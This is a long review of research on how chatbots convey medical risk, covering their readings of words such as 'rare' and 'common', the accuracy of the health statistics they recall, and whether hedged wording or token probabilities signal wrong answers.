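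Patients often get words rather than numbers, whatever they prefer. Andreadis and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. *PlainPairs* (2026), a collection of US drug labels, compares the text for prescribers with the text for patients. Percentages appear in 91.5% of the adverse-reaction sections for prescribers but in only 3.3% of the Medication Guides that patients receive. Patients therefore typically learn that a reaction can occur, but not how often it occurred in trials. A chatbot that answers a patient in words is following common practice, and may have learned it from texts like these.

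### Four chatbots and ten words

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested how chatbots interpret these words. In March 2025 they wrote questions a patient might ask about the meaning of ten terms, including "rare", "common", "possible" and "likely". They varied the severity of the medical condition and whether the patient sounded anxious, and sent 800 prompts to each of four models.

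In their first experiment, Jackson and colleagues did not restrict how the models could answer. The table shows the percentage of replies that gave no number for the term. The paper calls all such replies abstentions, so the figures include vague answers as well as refusals. The last column is calculated from the others by assuming that half of the prompts had anxious wording, an assumption that fits the widths of the published confidence intervals.

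| Model | All prompts | Severe condition | Anxious wording | Calm wording (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% | 19.0% |

Anxious wording multiplied the odds of a reply without a figure by 4.63 (95% confidence interval 3.47 to 6.19), and a severe condition multiplied them by 3.25 (2.46 to 4.30). The odds here are the number of replies without a figure divided by the number with one. If half of a model's replies to calm questions had no figure (odds of 1 to 1), anxious wording would raise that share to 82%, and a severe condition would raise it to 76%.

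Anxious wording more than doubled the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies that gave no number. It could not raise that share much for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which rarely gave numbers anyway. Replies to anxious patients were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Reassurance may explain the missing numbers, but the experiment does not show why the models left them out. Jackson and colleagues find the pattern worrying because anxious people are more likely to look for health information online.

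In their second experiment, they changed the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) to require a single probability. These are the average figures for four of the ten terms when the condition was mild and the patient was calm.

| Term | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% |
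| Uncommon | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Common | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% |
| Very common | 67.2% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% |

The models' figures differed most for "common", where Gemini 2.0's figure was four times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Claude's figures for "common" and "uncommon" were nearly the same, at 16.5% and 15.0%. In 33 of the 40 model-term pairs, the average figure also changed significantly when the patient sounded anxious or the condition was severe.

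### "Rare" and "common" per 10,000 patients

Suppose 10,000 people take a drug whose label lists a side effect as rare. On the official scale, between 1 and 10 of them will have it. The models' average reading of "rare" is 4.2%, or 420 people, and the lay average is equivalent to 1,000. If the label lists the side effect as common, the official range is 100 to 1,000 people, the models' average of 36.2% is equivalent to 3,620, and the lay average to 5,870.

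| Term | Official scale | Average of the four models | Lay average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 to 10 | 420 | 1,000 |
| Uncommon | 10 to 100 | 1,180 | 1,760 |
| Common | 100 to 1,000 | 3,620 | 5,870 |
| Very common | 1,000 or more | 6,480 | 6,010 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay readings than to the official scale, and warn that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings. The models' averages for "rare" and "uncommon" were closer to lay readings if one compares ratios. Their 420 for "rare" is 42 times the top of the official band but less than half the lay figure. The conclusion does not hold for every model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.5% for "common" is much nearer to the official limit of 10% than to the lay average of 59%. For "likely" and "probable", which have no official definition for side effects, the models' averages were within three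 percentage points of the lay ones.

Such conversions could turn a vague answer into a wrong figure. Suppose a model has learned from drug labels that a reaction is rare, but not how often it occurs. It gives a patient this description, and the patient asks for a number. If the model converts "rare" as the four chatbots did, it will give a figure of about 4%. On the label, the word means less than 0.1%, so the figure is at least 42 times too high, even though the original answer was correct by the official definition. Jackson and colleagues did not test this sequence, but it seems a real risk given their results.

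Their study is indirect evidence about vague answers to factual questions, because it asked the models what a word means, not how frequent a condition or side effect is. A model might call a reaction "rare" only for frequencies below 0.1%, because drug labels do, and still say "4%" when asked what "rare" means. A model that fails to define "common" in numbers might still give a number when asked "How common is diabetes?" The models also had to give a single probability, so they couldn't give the official answer, which is a range.

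### Newer models

All four chatbots are now old, and the closest later tests don't include "rare" and "common". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain" and asked for a number from 0 to 100, without mentioning a medical condition or any other context. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but rated most of them somewhat more probable. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

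Other studies report similar results. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on "about even", and that GPT-3.5 was closer to human readings overall than GPT-4. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied words that express confidence in an answer and also found that models read "possible" as more certain than people do. The four chatbots in the medical study did not consistently fit this pattern. They put "possible" at 30% on average, below the lay figure of 43%, but individual models ranged from 14% to 56%.

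Petridis and colleagues point out that if a model attaches a higher probability to a word such as "unlikely" than its reader does, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure the reader too much. The figures from Jackson and colleagues suggest the opposite error for "rare". Patients read more risk into the word than the models do, so it could alarm them needlessly. Either word could therefore mislead a patient even if the model's estimate of the risk were correct.

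Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Four models, all small, were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than always answering 50. An error of 4.5 points matters little for a 60% chance, but it is larger than the official "rare" and "uncommon" bands combined. The models also had to answer in whole numbers, so they could not give a frequency such as 0.05%.

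In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates, for example for cancer or a severe allergic reaction to a drug, and asked them to pick one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4 always picked the same phrase for the same data, whether the subject was cancer or restaurants. Its phrases were off by 8 percentage points on average, measured against the midpoints of an expert scale. The other models in that comparison were off by 24 to 41 points, and all of the models tended to overstate the risk.

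GPT-5.4's result suggests that at least one newer model uses probability words far more consistently than the chatbots of early 2025 did. Most of the other models tested were small, so we can infer little from the comparison about other leading models. The lowest risk that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues simulated was centred on 5%, which the European scale would call "common". Nearly all the side effects that a label calls "uncommon", "rare" or "very rare" would be less likely than any of the risks the models had to describe.

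## How accurate the figures are when models give them

A figure is more useful than a word like "common" only if it is roughly right. In the two main tests of published biomedical quantities, between 22% and 43% of the models' answers were wrong. Both tests used models from 2023 and early 2024, which developers have since replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the closest tests of newer models, the models still make large errors in health statistics, though the questions are somewhat different.

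### Three chatbots and four diseases

Zhu and colleagues at the drug company Sanofi wanted to know whether chatbots could supply background rates for drug safety research. A background rate is how often a condition occurs in people who do not take the drug. Suppose 60 out of a million people develop pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) in the year after a new vaccine. If the background rate is 30 per million a year, the vaccine needs investigating. But researchers could miss a possible problem if a chatbot wrongly gives the rate as 60.

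The team wrote 21 questions about prevalence and incidence in the United States. Eleven were about high blood pressure and diabetes, and ten were about two rarer diseases, laryngeal cancer and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. In autumn 2023 the researchers put each question to three chatbots on two different dates, so each chatbot gave 42 replies. They took their benchmarks from sources such as government statistics and peer-reviewed articles, and applied their 10% margin. The number of wrong answers in the table is 42 minus the other two counts.

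| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 32 | 9 | 1 | 22% |
| Bard | 21 | 15 | 6 | 42% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 19 | 7 | 16 | 27% |

ChatGPT-3.5 had the lowest accuracy but also the fewest wrong answers, because it gave no answer 16 times. Bard got two more answers right than ChatGPT-3.5 and eight more wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty for errors could reverse the order.

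All three chatbots did worse on the rarer diseases. ChatGPT-4 got 18 out of 22 right on the more common diseases and 14 out of 20 on the rarer ones, a drop small enough to be chance. Bard dropped from 14 out of 22 to 7 out of 20, and ChatGPT-3.5 from 16 out of 22 to 3 out of 20. ChatGPT-3.5 gave only seven wrong answers in the whole study, so at least 10 of its 17 failures on the rarer diseases were abstentions. Bard abstained only six times, so at least 7 of its 13 failures on the rarer diseases were wrong figures.

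Most rare diseases are probably harder than these two. Zhu and colleagues chose diseases with reliable benchmark data, so the figures for them probably appear in many documents. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested how accuracy varies with rarity, though for diagnosis rather than recall of figures. Language models did best on diseases that affect 1 to 9 people in 100,000, and their accuracy fell to almost zero for the rarest. A retrieval program that worked from patients' signs and symptoms did about equally well at every level of rarity.

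The chatbots often gave a different answer when asked the same question on another date. Zhu and colleagues called two replies consistent if they were within 10% of each other, and left out questions that a chatbot answered on neither date. ChatGPT-4 was consistent on 15 of 21 questions, Bard on 11 of 19 and ChatGPT-3.5 on 7 of 15. These counts imply that ChatGPT-3.5 answered four questions on only one of the two dates, which could explain half of its eight inconsistencies.

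References were a poor guide to whether a figure was right. ChatGPT-4 supplied 52 references, all to real sources, but only 27 contained the information needed to answer the question correctly. Nine of Bard's references did not exist, seven had errors such as a wrong page number, and five were too incomplete to trace. ChatGPT-3.5 gave no references. Fabricated references were still a problem in February 2025, when researchers tested five newer chatbots on health topics prone to misinformation. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that none of the five could produce a fully accurate reference list.

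Four diseases are too few for precise estimates of accuracy, and repeating the questions added less information than asking 21 new ones would have. Some of the "wrong" figures might have been right for another year or definition, such as diagnosed rather than total diabetes. Even so, ChatGPT-4 got roughly one in five answers wrong on well-documented diseases. Zhu and colleagues reasonably concluded that drug safety researchers should keep searching the literature themselves.

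### Choosing a range for 22,000 quantities

Avnat and colleagues asked far more questions but required less precision. In the 2025 journal version of their study, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered 24,542 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from a database of medical findings that the company Kahun compiled from more than 50,000 publications. Kahun also funded the study and employed most of its authors.

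Of these questions, 22,000 were numeric. A typical one asks how often people with a given disease have a given symptom, and offers a low, a middle and a high range along with "I do not know". The researchers set the ranges using the median of the values in the database and the typical distance from that median. For example, if the median were 30% and the typical distance 20 percentage points, the ranges would be under 10%, 10% to 50%, and over 50%. A model can therefore choose correctly with only a rough idea of the figure.

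| Result | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric questions answered | 63.7% | 96.4% |
| Right among numeric answers given | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| Right, as a share of all numeric questions | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all numeric questions | 24.6% | 41.7% |
| Semantic questions answered | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| Right among semantic answers given | 68.7% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the article's text because its table puts two of the numeric percentages in the wrong cells. Claude 3 Opus was more accurate than GPT-4 when it answered, but it declined more than a third of the numeric questions. GPT-4 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

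The questions that Claude 3 Opus declined and GPT-4 answered were somewhat harder than those both models answered, at least for GPT-4. According to the published counts, GPT-4 chose the right range for 51.5% of these 7,348 questions, compared with 59.5% of the questions that both models answered.

Two doctors and four medical students answered 100 of the numeric questions for comparison with the models. At first they could answer "I do not know", and then they guessed on the questions where they had chosen it. The models answered the same questions with and without that option.

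| Who answered | Right, with "I do not know" allowed | Right, with an answer required |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and students | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4 | 55.8% | 53.3% |
| Always choosing the most common range | | 47% |
| Choosing at random | | 33% |

Even with just three ranges to choose from, GPT-4 scored only 6 points higher than a program that always picks the same range. In the full collection, the middle range is correct for 52% of the questions with three ranges, so a model that had learned only that most symptoms are neither very rare nor nearly universal could score about 52%.

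The people scored much higher than both models, but the comparison was small, with only six people and 100 questions. Kahun also sells a diagnostic tool built on the same database, so it has a commercial interest in showing that language models are weak on numbers. The researchers averaged the values when the database held several for the same question, so a model that had learned the figure from one of those studies could choose a different range and be marked wrong.

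Semantic questions ask for names rather than numbers, for example the most common symptoms of a disease. Claude 3 Opus scored 7 percentage points higher on them than on numeric questions, and GPT-4 scored 12 points higher. Avnat and colleagues suggest that splitting text into tokens limits how well models handle numbers, but their experiment doesn't test this. Medical texts also name the main symptoms of a disease more often than they give each one's frequency, which could produce the same gap. In addition, a semantic question can have up to five correct answers, while a numeric one has only one.

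Accuracy also varied by field of medicine. Claude 3 Opus was most accurate on cancers, at 69%, while GPT-4 was least accurate on them, at 53%. How often a model answered questions in a field did not reliably indicate how accurate its answers were. Across groups of disorders, the correlation between answer rate and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance in either model.

### A correct fraction with the wrong percentage

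A model can recall a figure correctly and still give a wrong answer. *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Morreel, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2024) tested six chatbots in June 2023 on a medical licensing exam from the University of Antwerp. One question asked for the approximate risk that a 40-year-old woman will have a child with Down syndrome. The options were 1% (the correct answer), 3%, 5% and 10%.

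| Chatbot | Option chosen | Risk given in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10% | "1 in 100 or 10%" |
| Bard | 3% | 1 in 100, then 3 in 100 |
| Claude Instant | 3% | 1 in 50, then 1 in 100 |
| Claude+ | 5% | 2% to 5% |

Three of the four wrong replies contain the correct figure, 1 in 100. ChatGPT converted it to a percentage incorrectly, although in the same reply it correctly gave the risk at age 25 as 1 in 1,250, or 0.08%. A patient who remembered only the wrong percentage would overestimate the risk tenfold. Bard turned 1 in 100 into 3%, the option it had already chosen. A model writes its reply piece by piece, so an explanation that follows a wrong choice may end up supporting it.

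A reader can catch this kind of error without knowing the true risk, because 1 in 100 cannot equal 10% or 3%. Claude+'s answer is consistent with its own explanation, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal an error in it. A scoring program might also miss the inconsistency in ChatGPT's reply, marking it right if it searched for "1 in 100" and wrong if it looked for a percentage.

The same chatbots averaged 68% on the exam as a whole, against 61% for the 95 students who had taken it, and the two best, Bing and GPT-4, scored 76%. A chatbot that does well on a medical exam can still give inaccurate risks, because risks make up only a small part of such exams.

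### Newer models

Chatbots now do well on many general health questions. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 with 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination. Gemini answered 98% correctly, and ChatGPT had the lowest score, 86%. The questions came from a government information website and covered vaccination broadly, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately chatbots give specific figures, such as how often a vaccine causes a fever.

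In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, half of them on health. One set of 100 health questions came from NHANES, the US health survey behind many of the diabetes figures above. The other set used national estimates of high blood pressure, diabetes, obesity and body mass index. The remaining 200 questions were about personality traits and jobs.

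The table shows results for six of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The median error, given as a percentage of the true value, is the error that half of a model's answers exceed. It covers all four subjects, not just health.

| Model | No usable answer, low effort | No usable answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
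|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 10.2% | 79.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 89.9% | 91.0% |

An error of 22.9% would turn the US diabetes prevalence of 15.8% into about 12% or 19%. Someone given either figure would still know that diabetes is neither rare nor near-universal, but both fall outside the 10% margin that Zhu and colleagues allowed. At high effort, every model in the table would have exceeded that margin on more than half of its answers.

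DeepSeek-Reasoner had a median error of 5.9% at low effort, but it ran out of its reasoning allowance on most questions and answered only 11% of them. Hobor and colleagues think those were the easier ones. When the model answered every question, its median error was four times as large. The very large errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are harder to explain. Lack of knowledge may not be the only cause, since Claude Opus 4.5, from the same company and generation, did much better. Confusion over units, such as writing 0.16 for 16%, would produce errors of nearly 100%, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

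On the NHANES questions, the models tended to guess too low, with a median estimate of 18.0% against a median true value of 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues suggest that models fall back on low prevalences when unsure. They also compared the models with a rule that always answers 50%. The models' estimates were closer to the truth than 50% in 97.5% of cases where the true value was below 20%, but in only 57.8% of cases where it was above 50%. The 97.5% figure is less impressive than it sounds because, if the true prevalence is 5%, any estimate below 50% beats the rule, including one of 45%.

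These questions ask for statistics about particular groups, which the researchers calculated from survey data and which may not appear in any publication. A well-known prevalence should be easier to give, but results from single studies may not be. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and how large the main effect was. The model reported recalling 14 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was close to the published one.

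That test allowed a generous margin. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, and accepted any answer within 0.20 of the reported value. If a paper reported 0.50, any answer from 0.30 to 0.70 would have passed. The papers were not biomedical, but a figure from a single clinical trial may be just as hard to recall, even for a model that recognises the trial's title.

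These tests did not include the latest models. On AA-Omniscience's general questions, some 2026 models gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did in 2025, so the newest models may well recall biomedical figures better too. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' 21 questions would take little work and would show how much models' answers have changed since 2023.

### Supplying the model with a source

Supplying reference material raised ChatGPT-4's accuracy to 89.5% in Zhu and colleagues' study, but this was an exploratory test of one chatbot. No whole number of replies out of 42 gives that percentage (17 out of 19 does), so the questions were probably not quite the same. About one answer in ten was still wrong even with the right figure available. Someone also had to find the right documents first, which is most of the work the chatbot was meant to save.

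Newer models make fewer mistakes when they read from a document. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't invent or distort anything in 75 answers each, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano invented or distorted something seven times. Omissions were much more common, and GPT-5 alone made 67. The questions were about evidence in general, not just figures.

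Reporting results from a whole field of research is harder. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a 2026 case study, had Gemini and GPT draft updates to treatment guidelines for a type of lymphoma. Gemini reported 20 of 23 study results correctly and GPT 16 of 26. GPT also took the wrong data from studies 15 times and cited 12 studies that did not exist. The drafts looked plausible, so a reader would have had to check each figure against the original study.

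A model with web search selects its own sources. Bard was less accurate than ChatGPT-4 even though only Bard could search the web, but the two chatbots also differed in other ways. Hobor and colleagues isolated the effect of search by testing the same models with and without it on 25 questions from each of their four question sets.

Search made the answers worse overall. It brought the estimate closer to the truth in only 39.8% of comparisons, and in 25% of those on NHANES questions. It made little difference on the national health statistics, where it improved 47% of estimates. Across all subjects, search more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error and raised Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error roughly halved, but with 32 comparisons this could be chance.

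One likely reason is that no web page gave the exact statistic. A model that searches for the share of a certain age group with high blood pressure may find the share for all adults, or for another year, and give that instead. Search should help more with a published figure, such as the overall prevalence of diabetes, but a small test on unpublished statistics cannot show whether it does. Either way, a user can open the source and check whether its population, definition and year match the question.

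A model may leave out figures even when it has the document that contains them. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews uploaded research papers on six medical procedures and treatments to ChatGPT and asked it to explain the risks to an average patient. ChatGPT left out every percentage. In the chemotherapy paper, 95% of patients reported weakness and 77% nausea, but ChatGPT wrote only that patients "may feel very tired or weak" and have nausea. Missing knowledge cannot explain these vague answers, because ChatGPT had been given the figures, so the cause was probably the request for an easy explanation.

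The researchers then uploaded each paper together with a patient leaflet. When the prompt mentioned neither file, the summary included nothing from the paper. When the prompt named both files and said that ChatGPT could include useful details from the paper, 94% of the items the researchers were looking for appeared, including percentages and extra side effects. They tested GPT-4 first, and GPT-5 gave consistent results. The two prompts may have shared a chat, which could have influenced the second result but is unlikely to explain the whole change from 0% to 94%. The chemotherapy figures came from a single study, so even an accurately copied percentage may not be right for a particular patient.

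More specific prompts also help when the user supplies no document. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Le Chat about screening for breast and prostate cancer. They scored the replies against standards for health information, which call for numbers on both benefits and harms. Prompts that contained more background knowledge produced better replies, but even with the researchers' best prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum.

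In a second experiment, 300 members of the public wrote their own prompts, with a median length of seven words. Replies to prompts written without guidance earned about 13% of the maximum score on one scale and 17% on the other. A short reminder to ask about the possible consequences of each medical option raised the scores moderately, but they remained below the standard. The scales cover much more than whether the figures are right, so a low score may mean that the chatbot gave no figures at all.

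## Whether hedged wording marks a doubtful answer

In the tests above, at least one in five of the figures that chatbots gave was wrong. Hedged wording is a weak guide to which figures a reader should check. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Wrong with Confidence* that three-quarters of the wrong answers from five models contained no hedge. The wording would be a useful warning if a model wrote "I think it's around 16%" when it was likely to be wrong and "it's 15.8%" when it was likely to be right.

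### Scoring a hedge

A useful hedge appears often on wrong answers and seldom on right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every wrong answer is rated more doubtful than every right one. The 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for comparing repeated answers is an AUROC.

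AUROC is easy to calculate if each answer either has a hedge or does not. Let w be the share of wrong answers with a hedge and r the share of right answers with one. The wrong answer in a pair carries more doubt with probability w(1 − r), and the two tie with probability wr + (1 − w)(1 − r). Adding half of the ties gives

AUROC = w(1 − r) + ½[wr + (1 − w)(1 − r)] = ½ + ½(w − r)

A model that hedged 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 0.85. A model that began every reply with "I think" would score 0.5, as would one that never hedged.

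*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it can be high when calibration is poor. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence for all its right answers and 95% for all its wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1, but it is poorly calibrated because none of the answers given 95% confidence are right.

### Hedges in ordinary answers

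Sadi and colleagues put 142 factual questions to five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and again without a key detail. They told the models to answer accurately and concisely, and did not mention uncertainty. Two raters sorted the answers by wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely").

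| Share of answers with a hedge | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 8.2% | 22.3% |
| Key detail missing | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| All answers | 11.1% | 24.7% |

The models hedged wrong answers about twice as often as right ones, but 75.3% of wrong answers still had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56. (The formula above gives 0.57 because it doesn't distinguish qualified from assertive wording.) Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, so a hedge is a good reason to check a figure. But answers without a hedge were still wrong 40.2% of the time, so plain wording isn't a reliable sign that a figure is right.

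Only 28 of the 142 questions came from a test of clinical knowledge, and probably few asked for a number. The instruction to be concise may have discouraged hedges. The raters also counted "likely" as qualified rather than hedged, so some of the "unhedged" wrong answers expressed mild doubt.

Both raters initially marked many replies as wrong answers when the model had only asked for the missing detail. They agreed closely because they had made the same mistake. After an audit, Sadi and colleagues relabelled 247 replies as abstentions, and the figures here include that correction.

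The study did not include leading commercial models, but Radau (2026), in *MRI-Eval*, found that hedged wording was no better a sign of errors with GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. These models and Llama 3.3 each answered 1,365 questions about MRI physics and scanners in their own words. The commercial models got about 60% right and Llama 3.3 got 37%. Across all 5,460 answers, words such as "maybe" and "possibly" had no reliable relationship with errors.

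Some hedges in that study were about the question rather than the model's knowledge. On questions about one manufacturer's equipment, 1.7% of replies hedged because the question did not specify a scanner. When Radau named the scanner, the share fell to 0.07%, although the models still gave wrong answers to most questions about operating it.

### Questions with a missing detail

A question that leaves out something essential gives a model an obvious reason for doubt. In one of Sadi and colleagues' examples, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The table shows how the five models responded to both versions of the questions.

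| Outcome | Full question | Key detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification or refusal | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Wrong among answers given | 39.1% | 52.0% |

The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed at the rest. Their guesses were wrong more often than their answers to the full questions, but the wording hardly changed. Wrong answers were hedged 27.3% of the time when the detail was missing and 22.3% when it was present, a difference that could be due to chance. The models stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

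The question "How common is diabetes?" is less seriously incomplete, because it has several correct answers. If models treat it like the questions in the study, they will usually give one figure without naming the population it describes. Adding "I think" to that figure would not help much. A reader given "15.8% of US adults aged 20 and over, including undiagnosed cases" would know exactly what to check, even without a hedge.

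### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, though users seldom see these numbers. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter shows how strongly the model favoured it. If A has a probability of 0.98, no other letter was close, but if A has 0.45 and C has 0.40, C was almost as likely.

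Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared models' token probabilities with their stated confidence. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for an answer letter and a confidence level from 0 to 100. The table shows the AUROC of each measure for five of the models.

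| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

For all nine models, token probability was a better sign of a correct answer than stated confidence. Stated confidence was of little use because it hardly varied. The models usually gave a multiple of five above 80, whether they were right or wrong. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cutoff, its answers were right 98% of the time, compared with 66% below it. With the best cutoff for stated confidence, the figures were 95% and 79%. The researchers chose the cutoffs using the same questions, so both would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

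Token probabilities are better for choosing which answers to check than for estimating how likely an answer is to be right. In tests on medical images, *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) found that the token probability of the answer was among the best signals for ranking answers in 11 of 12 models, but in several of those models it was also among the worst calibrated.

Stated confidence seems to be a better guide to correctness in newer models. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol to give a probability for each option on 1,373 medical exam questions. The AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o, though the two sets of questions differ. The probabilities were still too high. GPT-6 Sol gave at least 0.9 to 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors, so someone who checked only the answers below 0.9 would miss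 about three-quarters of the errors. Keeping only the most confident half or so of the answers worked better, raising accuracy from 82.7% to 94.2%.

The same study tested Jev, a program that assigns probabilities to fixed options instead of writing text. Jev gave a probability of 0.9 or more to only 13.9% of its wrong answers, so a high probability from Jev was a better sign of a correct answer than one from GPT-6 Sol. But Jev made more errors overall, and the half of its answers with the highest probabilities was no more accurate than GPT-6 Sol's most confident half.

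Both systems usually failed to choose "I don't know or cannot answer" when it was the correct option. Of the 162 questions where it was correct, GPT-6 Sol chose it for 8.6% and Jev for 10.5%. A model's tendency to answer may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy, which fits the weak link Avnat and colleagues found between answer rate and accuracy.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes a figure. "15.8%", "about 16%" and "roughly one in six" share the probability even though they agree, so a low probability for one of them need not mean that the model is uncertain about the quantity. It also matters which digit is uncertain, since uncertainty about the "8" in 15.8% hardly matters, but uncertainty about the "1" could mean that the model nearly wrote 25%.

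Token probabilities can also be hard to obtain. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because developers could not get token probabilities from them at the time. The service Sadi and colleagues used returned none, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho received only incomplete ones for GPT-6 Sol.

### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

A token probability shows how strongly a model favours a piece of text, not how common a disease is. Suppose someone describes an adult and asks whether that person has diabetes, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3. That does not mean that 30% of similar adults have diabetes, or even that the model would answer 30% if asked for the prevalence.

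Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether such numbers can be used to estimate a patient's risk. They gave two openly available models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. In one method, the models answered yes or no, and the researchers used the token probability of "yes" as the risk. In the other, the models stated a percentage.

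In this study, AUROC is the chance that the model gives a patient with the disease a higher probability than a patient without it, so it compares patients rather than answers. The average was 0.50 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages, so neither distinguished patients with the disease from those without it. The token probabilities stayed between 0.323 and 0.337, although 43% of the patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure. A conventional statistical model trained on the same kind of records did better for all three conditions.

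Bentegeac and colleagues used token probabilities to predict whether a model's answer to an exam question was right, while Gao and colleagues used them to predict whether a patient was ill, so their results do not contradict each other. Both models that Gao and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones may estimate risks more accurately when asked for a percentage. Even so, if a model writes "the prevalence is 15%" with a token probability of 0.9, the 0.9 is the probability the model assigns to that wording, and the 15% is its estimate of the prevalence.

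### Medical disclaimers

A disclaimer such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice" also expresses caution, but it applies to the whole reply, whereas "I think the prevalence is about 16%" casts doubt on one figure. When a reply contains five figures and ends with a disclaimer, readers can't tell from the disclaimer which figures might be wrong.

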